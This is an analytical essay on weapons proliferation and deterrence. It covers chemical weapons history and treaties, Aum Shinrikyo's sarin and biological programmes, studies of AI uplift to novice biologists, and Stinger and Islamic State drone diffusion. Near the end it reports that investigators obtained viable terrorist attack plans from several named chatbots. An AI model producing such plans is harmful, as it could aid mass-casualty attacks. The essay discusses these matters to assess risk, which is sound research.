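On 16 March 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian troops and Kurdish guerrillas had just captured. Most of the dead were civilians. American officials at first suggested that Iran shared the blame. The United States, the Soviet Union and several European governments did not want Iran to win the war, so Saddam Hussein had little reason to expect punishment. European companies had sold Iraq much of the equipment and raw material for its chemical weapons. In 1985 the Australia Group, made up mostly of Western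 governments, began coordinating export controls on such goods.

The effect of feared retaliation is easier to see when the same state used gas against some enemies but not others. Japan gassed Chinese forces for years but almost never used gas against the Americans, who could have retaliated on a far larger scale. Iraq gassed Iranians and Kurds but did not use its chemical warheads against the American-led coalition in 1991. The US secretary of state, James Baker, had warned the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that chemical attacks would bring severe retaliation, and Aziz later said that Iraq had feared a nuclear response. Price and Tannenwald write that American officials had effectively ruled out a nuclear response, so the threat may have worked even though they did not intend to carry it out. Syria built its chemical stocks partly to deter Israel but used them on its own citizens.

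All three comparisons fit deterrence, but they also fit the simpler explanation that gas is more effective against people without chemical weapons because they usually lack gas masks and training too. *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020) argues that modern armies gave up gas because it doesn't suit the way they fight. The coalition troops of 1991 had protective suits and moved fast, so Iraq might have gained little by gassing them even if nobody had threatened retaliation.

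### The stocks that Britain and Germany never used

At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany exchanged pledges not to use gas first. Both expected the pledges to fail and prepared for gas warfare. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but Hitler's advisers wrongly thought the Allies might have them too. Neither country used gas against the other on the battlefield. The German government murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, with poison gas in the extermination camps, where the victims could not retaliate.

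Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, examined several incidents that could have started a gas war:

- In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and killed several Germans. German commanders assumed that Poland's leaders had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda.
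- In the summer of 1941 the German army received five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and 12 of its soldiers had mustard gas wounds. It decided that the Soviets had perhaps dropped a single gas bomb and took no action.
- In December 1943 German aircraft bombing the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs, which the Allies were keeping in case they needed to retaliate. About 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from the gas. The Allies at first covered up the cause.
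- At Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied weapons store and released gas that drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that the release was an accident, and the German believed him.

Other accidents in the same war did lead to escalation. German aircraft bombed London in August 1940, apparently by mistake. Britain retaliated by bombing Berlin, and both sides were soon attacking cities. Legro attributes the difference to what each service wanted to do. The Royal Air Force had built itself around strategic bombing. British army officers disliked gas because it complicated the battlefield and brought civilian chemists into their work. German generals planned fast advances, and gas slowed troops and clogged supply lines. Officers who didn't want a gas war therefore had reason to explain away accidents involving gas.

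This explains details that fear of retaliation does not, but the dislike had limits. In June 1940 the head of the British army, John Dill, proposed gassing German troops if they landed on British beaches, and Britain prepared to do it. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study gas attacks on Germany, and they opposed the idea. Legro stresses that they did not want to give up conventional bombs to make room for gas, but their planners also warned of German retaliation. In a later chapter, *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, Legro (2000) adds that Germany was short of raw materials and could not yet deliver many of its newest agents, and that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the German armed forces.

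Fear of retaliation could also protect an attacker. Reports in 1942 left little doubt that Japan was using gas in China, but the British army preferred to ignore them because a gas war might spread to poorly protected India. That same year Stalin feared a German gas attack, and Churchill promised to respond to one as if Germany had attacked Britain. This promise, a form of extended deterrence, alarmed Britain's military chiefs because they had no way to check a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas. A false or mistaken report could have drawn Britain into chemical warfare.

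### What a norm adds

Price and Tannenwald ask why fear of retaliation should have prevented gas attacks but not the bombing of cities, which also invited retaliation and killed far more people. They argue that governments had already set gas apart as something a civilised country doesn't use, and they attribute this partly to chance. In the 1920s, American and British lobbyists for the chemical industry and the gas warfare services exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and funding. This frightened the public and strengthened demands for a ban. The diplomats who negotiated the Geneva Protocol could then present it as repeating earlier bans, including the one of 1899 that nobody had taken seriously.

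The strongest evidence that a norm restrained the use of gas comes from the American war against Japan. Gas would have been effective against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, and Japan had little ability to retaliate against Americans. Fear of retaliation therefore does not explain American restraint well, though Japan could have gassed more Chinese people in response. A lack of military usefulness explains it even less well. President Franklin Roosevelt detested gas and announced in 1943 that the United States would not use it first.

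American soldiers mostly accepted the limit on using gas first. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* analyses a 1944 survey of enlisted men in Hawaii, in which 67% favoured using gas against Japan only in retaliation and 24% favoured using it first. The majority may partly have been repeating official policy, but they opposed first use even in a total war against an enemy that had itself used gas.

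A norm against gas can explain the colonial cases only if it protected some people and not others, and Price and Tannenwald argue that it did. The Hague ban applied only to wars between its signatories, and Italy defended its conduct by saying that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. But fear of retaliation better explains why Germany did not start a gas war against the Soviet army, which had gas of its own, even though German leaders considered Soviet citizens subhuman.

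| Case | Fear of retaliation | Military dislike of gas | A norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany did not gas each other | Explains it | Explains it | Fits Britain better than Germany |
| Japan gassed Chinese forces but almost never Americans | Explains it | Does not, since it was the same army | Only if it excluded the Chinese |
| The United States did not gas the Japanese | Explains little | Explains part | Explains it |
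| Italy gassed Ethiopians | Explains why nothing stopped Italy | Does not | Only if it excluded Ethiopians |
| Iraq gassed Iranians and Kurds | Explains why nothing stopped Iraq | Does not | Does not, though Iraq denied it for years |

Fear of retaliation fits the most cases, but the norm against gas helps to explain why governments treated any use of it as grounds for retaliation. A threat to answer gas with gas works best when both sides have the same understanding of what would trigger it, as they did by 1939.

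### Banning possession as well as use

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, two years after a Japanese sect released sarin in the Tokyo subway. It bans making, owning and using chemical weapons, and it requires members to destroy their stocks. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it makes no exception for any state. It has 193 members. Egypt and North Korea have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

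The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), verified the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last declared weapon, one of its own, at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023 (OPCW, 2023). VOA reported that this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire declared category of weapons of mass destruction.

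Old chemical weapons remain in the ground. At the OPCW's conference in November 2026, China said that Japan had missed four deadlines for destroying chemical shells its army abandoned in China and might miss a fifth in 2027 (Xinhua, *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons*, 2026).

Syria exposed a more serious weakness in the inspections, which rely on what a government declares. *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Arab News, 2026) reports that Syria joined the treaty in 2013 to avoid the air strikes the United States had threatened after Ghouta. By the following year, the OPCW had verified the destruction of the declared stockpile, but President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz, *Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026). American missiles damaged one airbase after the Khan Shaykhun attack in 2017, but this was too little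 to deter a government fighting to survive, and a chlorine attack followed at Douma a year later.

Price (2013) argued soon after Ghouta that the outcry had strengthened the norm, and noted that both sides in Syria denied using gas. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* lists reasons for doubt, including that no military strikes followed and that prosecutions were unlikely. Assad's later attacks support the doubters, and the norm seems to have affected what his government admitted more than whether it used gas.

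### What inspectors found in 2025 and 2026

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government gave inspectors far more access. In May 2026, the inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets (Associated Press, 2026). Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). Russia's delegate told the UN Security Council that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and that the findings needed careful checking (United Nations, *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). In July, the OPCW restored the voting rights that Syria had lost in 2021 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). Inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014, but they found these weapons only after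 the government that hid them had fallen.

In Ukraine the dispute is about tear gas, which police may use but armies may not as a method of warfare. Ukraine says it has recorded more than 14,000 Russian attacks with riot-control agents and toxic chemicals since 2022. OPCW-approved laboratories confirmed tear gas in samples from a trench that Ukraine said a Russian drone had hit in September 2024. In November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot* (2026). Russia denies using banned munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. The laboratory results don't show who put the tear gas in the trench, and the 34 countries asked the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. Western intelligence services believe that Russian troops use the gas to drive Ukrainians into the open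 and then shoot them, which would give tear gas a military value it lacks on its own.

The OPCW's governing council is also examining allegations that Sudan's army used chlorine in the country's civil war. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that Sudan will lose its seat on the council in May 2027. Sudan's government says a national committee is checking the claims (allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026)). The treaty lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another member's territory, but none has done so. According to Koblentz, the United States, long one of the inspectorate's main supporters, has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

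## Aum Shinrikyo: chemical and biological weapons in private hands

Governments carried out all the gas attacks described so far, but Aum Shinrikyo, a religious sect in Japan, also made the nerve agent sarin and killed people with it in 1994 and 1995. The sect spent years trying to make biological weapons too, but failed. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, called it the only group that had tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents.

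Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) give the fullest account of these programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*. They wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, and relied heavily on interviews with imprisoned members, many of whom had been sentenced to death. Prison rules limited each meeting to an hour and forbade recording, and only two of the researchers spoke Japanese. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, never talked to them, so their account of it depends on what his colleagues could recall some twenty years later.

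### The sect's aims, money and scientists

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984. He taught that the world was heading for catastrophe. According to Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, he first said his followers could prevent it, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Followers who became monks or nuns cut off their families and gave the sect everything they owned. Others paid thousands of dollars to drink a vial of Asahara's blood.

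The sect had about 1,300 followers in 1987 and 10,000 in Japan by 1995. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996) puts its worldwide membership at about 50,000, more than half of them in Russia, and its assets at over $1 billion. It owned about two dozen properties in Japan and bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. Some of its projects were fantasies. It bought land in Australia to look for uranium for a nuclear weapon, and members visited an archive in Serbia to research earthquake machines.

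But several of the leaders had serious scientific training. Hideo Murai had studied astrophysics, Endo had done postgraduate research on viruses at Kyoto University, Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor, and Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. They joined for spiritual reasons, and the weapons work came later.

The violence grew gradually. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a religious exercise, and the leaders secretly burned the body. A few months later they killed a friend of his who wanted to leave. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and baby son.

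Asahara and 24 other members ran for parliament in February 1990. The campaign cost about $7 million, and Asahara won 1,783 of about 500,000 votes. Bleek thinks this humiliation led the sect, which had been preparing for the apocalypse, to try to start it.

### The biological weapons that never worked

Soon after the election, Asahara ordered his scientists to obtain botulinum toxin, one of the most potent poisons known. They tried to find their own source of the bacterium that makes it, probably because they feared that police could trace an order from a laboratory collection. Danzig and colleagues estimate that the scientists produced 450 tonnes of liquid. In 1990 the cult sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities didn't notice. One member had slipped into a production tank and nearly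 drowned, but showed no symptoms.

Asahara had meanwhile summoned his followers to a remote island to escape the coming disaster. About 1,000 came, and many decided to become monks or nuns, so the failed attack may have left the sect stronger.

In 1992 the sect turned to anthrax. It had a vaccine strain, which does not normally cause the disease, and some members hoped to make it lethal through genetic engineering, which Bleek judges was almost certainly beyond them. In 1993 the sect sprayed tonnes of the material from the roof of one of its buildings in Tokyo, again without making anybody ill. According to Bleek, Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

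Both efforts probably failed because the sect never had bacteria that could do harm. Endo had also trained on viruses and had little practical experience with bacteria. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel", whereas trained chemists can follow a recipe. The sect's record fits this, since Tsuchiya's chemical work succeeded while Endo's biological work failed.

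It is harder to say how much of the failure came from a lack of skill. Bleek points out that even with dangerous bacteria, the sect would still have had to grow them, avoid infection and spread them effectively. Any one of these steps could have stopped it. A better microbiologist might have noticed that the bacteria were not dangerous and still failed at a later step.

### Sarin in Matsumoto and Tokyo

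On the night of 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin from a converted refrigerator truck in the city of Matsumoto. They wanted to kill judges hearing a case against the sect. The judges survived, but seven other people died, and an eighth victim died in 2008. The attack injured more than 500 people.

In the second attack, during the morning rush hour on 20 March 1995, members released sarin on five trains on three lines of the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people died and about 6,000 went to hospital. A fourteenth victim died years later. The sect had made this sarin in a hurry, and its poor quality and the crude way members released it kept the toll down.

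The leaders had planned something much larger and built a factory to make sarin in bulk. Danzig and colleagues conclude that the factory never reached production, although the sect's laboratories made considerable amounts. Nakagawa told them that mass production was only a few years away. He was a doctor with no expertise in chemical plants, so his estimate may be wrong, but he knew the programme well and had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

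### Why the threat of punishment failed

The balance of power between states did not restrain Aum Shinrikyo. Japan's alliance with the United States protected it from other countries, but not from a group of its own citizens. Only the threat of punishment under Japanese law could have deterred the sect, and both p and C in the condition B < p × C were low.

Secrecy kept p, the chance of punishment, low. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, and ordinary members who staffed the weapons facilities often did not know what they were making. In August 1989 Tokyo's government registered the sect as a religious organisation after its members had protested and threatened to sue, which gave it tax advantages and some legal protection from official interference. Mistaken attribution also kept p low. After the Matsumoto attack, the police suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, a salesman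 who lived next to where the truck had parked, although his wife was in a coma from the gas and nobody could have made sarin from the chemicals he kept at home.

The sect's beliefs lowered C, the harm its members expected from punishment. Asahara taught that an enlightened person could kill someone burdened with bad karma to save that person from hell. After the Sakamoto murders, he told the killers that they had done the family good. Members who believed the world was about to end would also have expected any prison sentence to be short.

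The murders also left the killers with less to lose. A few days later, a senior aide warned them to keep quiet by reading them the applicable criminal law, which carried the death penalty. Because they already faced that penalty, a further crime would add little to their punishment if the police caught them. In the fuller condition, B < (p − q) × C, their q was already high because they could expect punishment even if they never attacked anyone again.

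Some invented numbers show how this can defeat deterrence. Suppose an attack is worth 10 to the leaders and punishment would cost them 1,000.

| Situation | p, if they attack | q, if they hold back | (p − q) × C | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The police suspect nothing | 0.5% | 0% | 5 | No |
| The police are investigating, but holding back still looks safe | 30% | 5% | 250 | Yes |
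| The leaders expect a raid within days | 95% | 94.5% | 5 | No |

The last row resembles Aum's situation in March 1995, when its leaders had learned that the police were planning a raid and attacked the subway partly to disrupt the investigation.

The sect did sometimes respond to pressure. In the autumn of 1990 the police arrested three leaders for land fraud, without knowing that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The leaders expected a raid and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. In January 1995, after a newspaper reported traces of sarin near the main compound, the sect destroyed most of its stock. People indifferent to punishment would probably not have taken these steps. The leaders' beliefs may have made the penalty seem smaller, but they still cared about being caught.

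### Secrecy, hierarchy and haste

Secrecy also kept the sect from using its own members' skills. It had thousands of followers, but the inner circle did most of the important weapons work itself and avoided asking outsiders for help. Danzig and colleagues think any similar group would face the same dilemma, because any expert who could help might also reveal the work.

The sect's hierarchy let Asahara order a weapons programme and pay for it without persuading anyone. But it also made the programme hard to run well, because he promoted people for their religious devotion and then let them make technical decisions. The sect began producing anthrax in bulk without any evidence that its strain could cause the disease. The leaders continued despite frequent accidents.

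Aum struggled to go from a small sample of its chemical agent to mass production, much as Libya struggled with its centrifuges. The sect had more relevant expertise than Libya in one respect, since Tsuchiya could make the agent himself, but running a factory also takes engineers and operators.

The case is still not very reassuring. Danzig and colleagues stress the sect's persistence. It switched weapons when one failed and continued through years of mistakes. Before the subway attack, it had used or tried to use biological agents against six targets and chemical agents against 11. A more patient group with the same money might have done far more damage.

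### Could the police have stopped it earlier?

The police ended the programme after the subway attack. They raided the sect's compounds two days later and arrested Asahara in May 1995. Japan executed him and 12 other members in 2018.

There had been many earlier warnings. Someone found a sect badge in the Sakamotos' home after they disappeared, but the police did not go to question the sect until 16 days after the murders, when Asahara was already in Germany. When neighbours complained about the smell from the anthrax spraying in 1993, officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. A prompt test might have shown that a religious group was spraying anthrax bacteria over a residential area, which would have been alarming even though it was a vaccine strain.

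Bleek argues for a "broken windows" approach to terrorism, in which the police respond firmly to a group's smaller crimes before it attempts larger ones. The land fraud arrests support this, because they interrupted the sect's weapons work even though the police did not know it existed. But they only delayed the biological programme, which the sect revived in 1992. Solving the Sakamoto murders would have done more, because it could have put several of the programme's leaders in prison before they had made any sarin.

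The warnings look clearer now than they did then. A few months after the subway attack, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) said that its findings might sound "farfetched and nearly science fictional". Danzig and colleagues also caution against expecting intelligence agencies to judge such a group correctly while it is still active. This is a fair defence of officials who failed to foresee a nerve gas attack, but a weaker one of the police, who didn't need to foresee an attack to investigate a family's disappearance.

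### Would AI supply the missing skill?

Danzig and colleagues withheld their appendix on how the sect made sarin because they didn't want to teach the next group. Withholding it works only while the information is hard to find elsewhere. AI models could make it easier to obtain, and they might also answer questions and diagnose failures, partly replacing the experienced colleagues Endo lacked.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the usual safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour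 sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and nobody taught them the techniques.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers chose the middle three as a model of the work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They mainly wanted to know how many people would complete all three.

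| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three, as the researchers had assumed | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Completed all three, as outside forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Completed all three, actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Grew cells successfully, actual result | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three tasks, so AI made no detectable difference to the main result. The AI group did better at growing cells, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did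 not finish.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the three tasks. The trial counts against the large benefit that most people expected, but it doesn't show that the models were useless.

It also complicates the usual view of tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be hard without a teacher. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that novices can learn some hands-on skills by watching others. Many struggled to assemble DNA, a task for which the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. Those are errors of explicit knowledge, and better models could correct them without anyone gaining manual skill.

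The trial's most important limit is that it tested models from mid-2025, the newest of which became available only days before it ended. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result doesn't show how much those of late 2026 would help. The researchers warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. The work would also be harder for a real group, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project.

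The trial is even weaker evidence about a group like Aum Shinrikyo, whose scientists were not novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts benefit more from AI because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. A virologist working with unfamiliar bacteria might gain more than an undergraduate with no laboratory experience, but the trial did not test this.

Other studies disagree about whether AI increases the risk of biological weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) contrasts two of them. A 2024 experiment found no significant improvement from using AI to plan a biological attack, while a December 2025 paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concluded that current models do increase the risk. The two used different methods and measured different outcomes, so they alone don't show that the danger grew between those dates.

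### Predicting the first major AI-enabled attack

In October 2026 the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors. In a pre-mortem, people assume that something has gone wrong and try to work out why. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It describes two hypothetical scenarios and makes nine predictions that later events could prove wrong.

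In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an interview with Pazzanese (2026), Casper explained that he and his co-authors count a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They took these thresholds partly from existing AI laws. The Tokyo subway attack would almost certainly have qualified if its planners had used AI.

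Casper thinks the general form of such an attack is fairly predictable, because companies and government institutes already focus on biological, chemical and cyber risks. He expects the AI used to be either a poorly safeguarded closed model, which its developer keeps on its own computers, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. A developer can improve the safeguards on a closed model or cut off a user, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight one.

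The prediction about the type of model is harder to test than it sounds. It rules out only a closed model with good safeguards, and after a major attack almost everyone would say the safeguards had been poor. For a fair test, someone would have to rate each model's safeguards before the attack. It may also be hard to establish that AI made the attack possible, since the group could have found the same advice without a model.

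Former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, said in interviews for *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) that the group had begun using AI years earlier. Juelich, one of Casper's co-authors, also cites a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, including plans to bomb American cities and attack the electrical grid. Plans alone would not have solved Aum Shinrikyo's main problem, making weapons that worked, but bombings and sabotage usually take less scientific skill than biological weapons do.

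CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Casper's study is about a single large attack, so a steady increase in smaller attacks could confirm the CSIS forecast without any of them reaching the study's threshold.

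## Portable missiles and small drones: weapons that became cheap

Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists but struggled to make weapons that worked. A group that obtains a finished weapon can skip most of that work. Much of the necessary skill is built into the Stinger, an American anti-aircraft missile that one person can fire from the shoulder, and into small commercial drones. Shoulder-fired missiles and small drones have reached far more unintended users than nuclear bombs have.

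### Stingers for the Afghan rebels

In 1986 the Reagan administration began giving Stingers to the mujahideen, the rebels fighting the Soviet army in Afghanistan. The missile weighs about 35 pounds and steers towards the heat of an aircraft engine. Officials in Washington argued over the risk from the start. Senator Dennis DeConcini warned that an anti-American guerrilla could use a Stinger to turn a US aircraft into a "bright orange inferno", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in ‘80s*.

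Small Arms Survey's *Big Issue, Big Problem?* (2004) estimates that the United States sent the Afghan rebels about 1,000 Stingers, of which 200 to 600 were never returned and 16 to 30 reached Iran. Iran Times cites news reports that the CIA supplied 1,200 and that the rebels had used only about 180 when the Soviets left in 1989. The Stinger's reputation rests partly on a claim that it shot down around 250 Soviet aircraft. The rebels could hardly have shot down that many with 180 missiles, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

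Nobody seems to have kept a reliable count. After some Stingers turned up in Iran, American officials stopped giving a group a second missile until it could show it had fired the first, one of them told the Los Angeles Times in 1988. The missile's benefit is also disputed. Small Wars Journal argued in 2023 that it worked well against aircraft but had little or no influence on the Soviet decision to withdraw.

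### Buying them back

After the war the CIA tried to buy the missiles back. By March 1994 Congress had reportedly authorised more than $65 million for this, about twice the original cost of all the Stingers, but the agency had recovered only a fraction of them (Roanoke Times' *Blunders Alleged in Plan to Recover U.S. Stingers* (1994)). According to Dawn's *26 Stingers retrieved, 200 still missing*, the Americans paid $65,000 for each missile in the early 1990s and $120,000 after September 2001, when they recovered 26 more. Slate blames the CIA's offers for driving up the black-market price. The rising price gave owners a good reason to wait, and many Afghan commanders also valued the missile as a weapon and a status symbol.

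Slate reports that the mujahideen passed some of their Stingers to rebels in Tajikistan, Chechnya and Algeria. It also cites Alan Kuperman's history of the transfer, which lists Somalia, Iraq, Zambia and North Korea among the countries that acquired some. In 2001 American intelligence thought the Taliban still had about 100.

Destroying such missiles before they leave a government's depot costs far less. The US General Accounting Office reported in *Nonproliferation* (2004) that American diplomats had persuaded other governments to destroy 8,155 surplus missiles of various makes. The State Department had contributed about $200,000, or roughly $25 per missile. Peacekeeping troops did the work in Bosnia, so the full cost was higher, but surely far below $100,000 per missile.

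### Why the missing missiles did less harm than feared

Between the 1970s and 2003, shoulder-fired missiles of all makes struck more than 40 civilian aircraft, killing over 600 people. But the General Accounting Office knew of only one missile attack on a civilian aircraft outside a war zone. In November 2002, terrorists fired two Soviet-designed SA-7s, not Stingers, at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa, Kenya, and missed.

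Dead batteries may not explain why there were so few attacks, though people often say they do. A Stinger needs a special battery that also cools the missile's sensor and runs for only a few minutes. Estimates of the battery's shelf life range from one year (an American source in 1988) to at least ten years (US government reports) and about twenty (the manufacturer). The longer estimates look more believable, since American officials tested some of the recovered Stingers and found that they still worked. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that a dead battery was easy to replace, but Small Arms Survey thought one would be hard to improvise, so a group without spares might still have been unable to fire its missiles.

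Small Arms Survey reports that the Mombasa launchers dated from 1978 but the missiles were made in 1993. This weakens its further argument that old missiles last, which relies on the weapons dating from 1978.

A lack of training probably mattered too. The operator has to find the target, start the battery and wait for the sensor to lock on, which can take more than ten seconds, and the missile will miss if the operator rushes. The Mombasa attackers reportedly fired from too close. Armies train soldiers on simulators that armed groups are not known to have, though the CIA and Pakistani intelligence trained the mujahideen.

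The United States put tighter controls on the Stingers it sold to allied governments. The sales contracts let American officials inspect the missiles, and for most years since 1982 the rules have required the officials to count every one. But the records were poor. Officials in one country found about 30% more Stingers than Washington had on file, and those in another counted the boxes without opening them. In 2003 the Group of Eight large economies and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 arms-exporting states, agreed on stricter export rules for all such missiles, but neither group could check compliance. The rules also couldn't protect stockpiles when a government collapsed. After Saddam Hussein fell that year, looting in Iraq may have doubled the number of missiles outside government control.

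### The Islamic State's quadcopters

In October 2016 a bomb hidden in a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. The Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held much of Iraq and Syria, had hidden the bomb there. Within months the group was dropping grenades from quadcopters, small four-rotor drones sold mostly for photography. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) describes the modification as a plastic tube and a release rod driven by a small motor.

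The group's drone bombing peaked in the spring of 2017, during the battle for Mosul, at between 60 and more than 100 bombings a month. The commander of US special operations forces, Raymond Thomas, recalled a day when about 70 drones nearly halted the Iraqi advance. The coalition's jets controlled the sky, but its troops could shoot at the drones only with rifles and machine guns. The drones also helped suicide drivers find their way through the city. Military officials believed the bombings killed more than a dozen people in all. The bombings injured many more, and one surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital was receiving at least ten victims a day.

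The group bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in seven countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers placed many of the orders through firms in Britain and Spain that looked like ordinary technology businesses, often paying with PayPal. A coalition strike killed one brother in December 2015, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several associates within days. The bombing campaign still began ten months later, probably because the group had other suppliers. Export controls could do little to stop the purchases, since the goods were legal and sold in shops all over the world.

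The campaign faded as the group lost its territory. By September 2017 the number of reported sightings had fallen to seven for the month.

### Money and organisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the speed at which a new way of fighting spreads depends on how much money it takes to buy or build the technology and how much an organisation must change its recruiting, training and operations to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Few will adopt an innovation when both requirements are high, and it should spread quickly when both are low. A review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* summarises his main cases.

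| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | Most navies bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter them instead |
| Nuclear weapons | High, but falling | Low | Few states built them, and many relied on an American guarantee |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it, but the older Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not |

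The Islamic State's use of bomb-dropping quadcopters supports Horowitz's view that organisation matters as well as price. The drones are cheap and seem to require little reorganisation. Plenty of armed groups could buy the same ones in 2016, but the Islamic State went much further with them. It had a central authority for weapons production, captured factories, and a four-page form for each flight, with checklists and a space for comments afterwards.

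It fits another part of his theory less well, because he expects bureaucratic groups to find change harder. The Islamic State was very bureaucratic, but it was also young, and Horowitz uses a group's age to measure its flexibility. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF think size would be a better measure. The choice matters because, without a measure chosen in advance, researchers can easily call any group that adopted a weapon flexible and any group that didn't rigid.

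### The case that drones would not spread

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that fears about drones were greatly exaggerated. They wrote that advanced weapons require laboratories, test sites and experience that a country can't easily borrow from other industries, and that using them well also takes trained staff and supporting infrastructure. They found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled with surveillance drones, unmanned combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive into a target.

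Gilli and Gilli went further in The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016). They argued that counting the drones held by more than 80 countries was like counting trains without looking at the railway network. Most countries had no communications satellites, so they could not control a drone much beyond 100 kilometres. Mortars and car bombs were better value for terrorists. Gilli and Gilli were particularly doubtful about Iran's drones, and noted that Turkey had not managed to build its own version of the American Predator.

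The Islamic State's record partly supports them. Its drones frightened soldiers and slowed an army, but hundreds of drone bombings killed only a dozen or so people, far fewer than its car bombs did. Large, reusable drones such as the American Reaper have also remained expensive.

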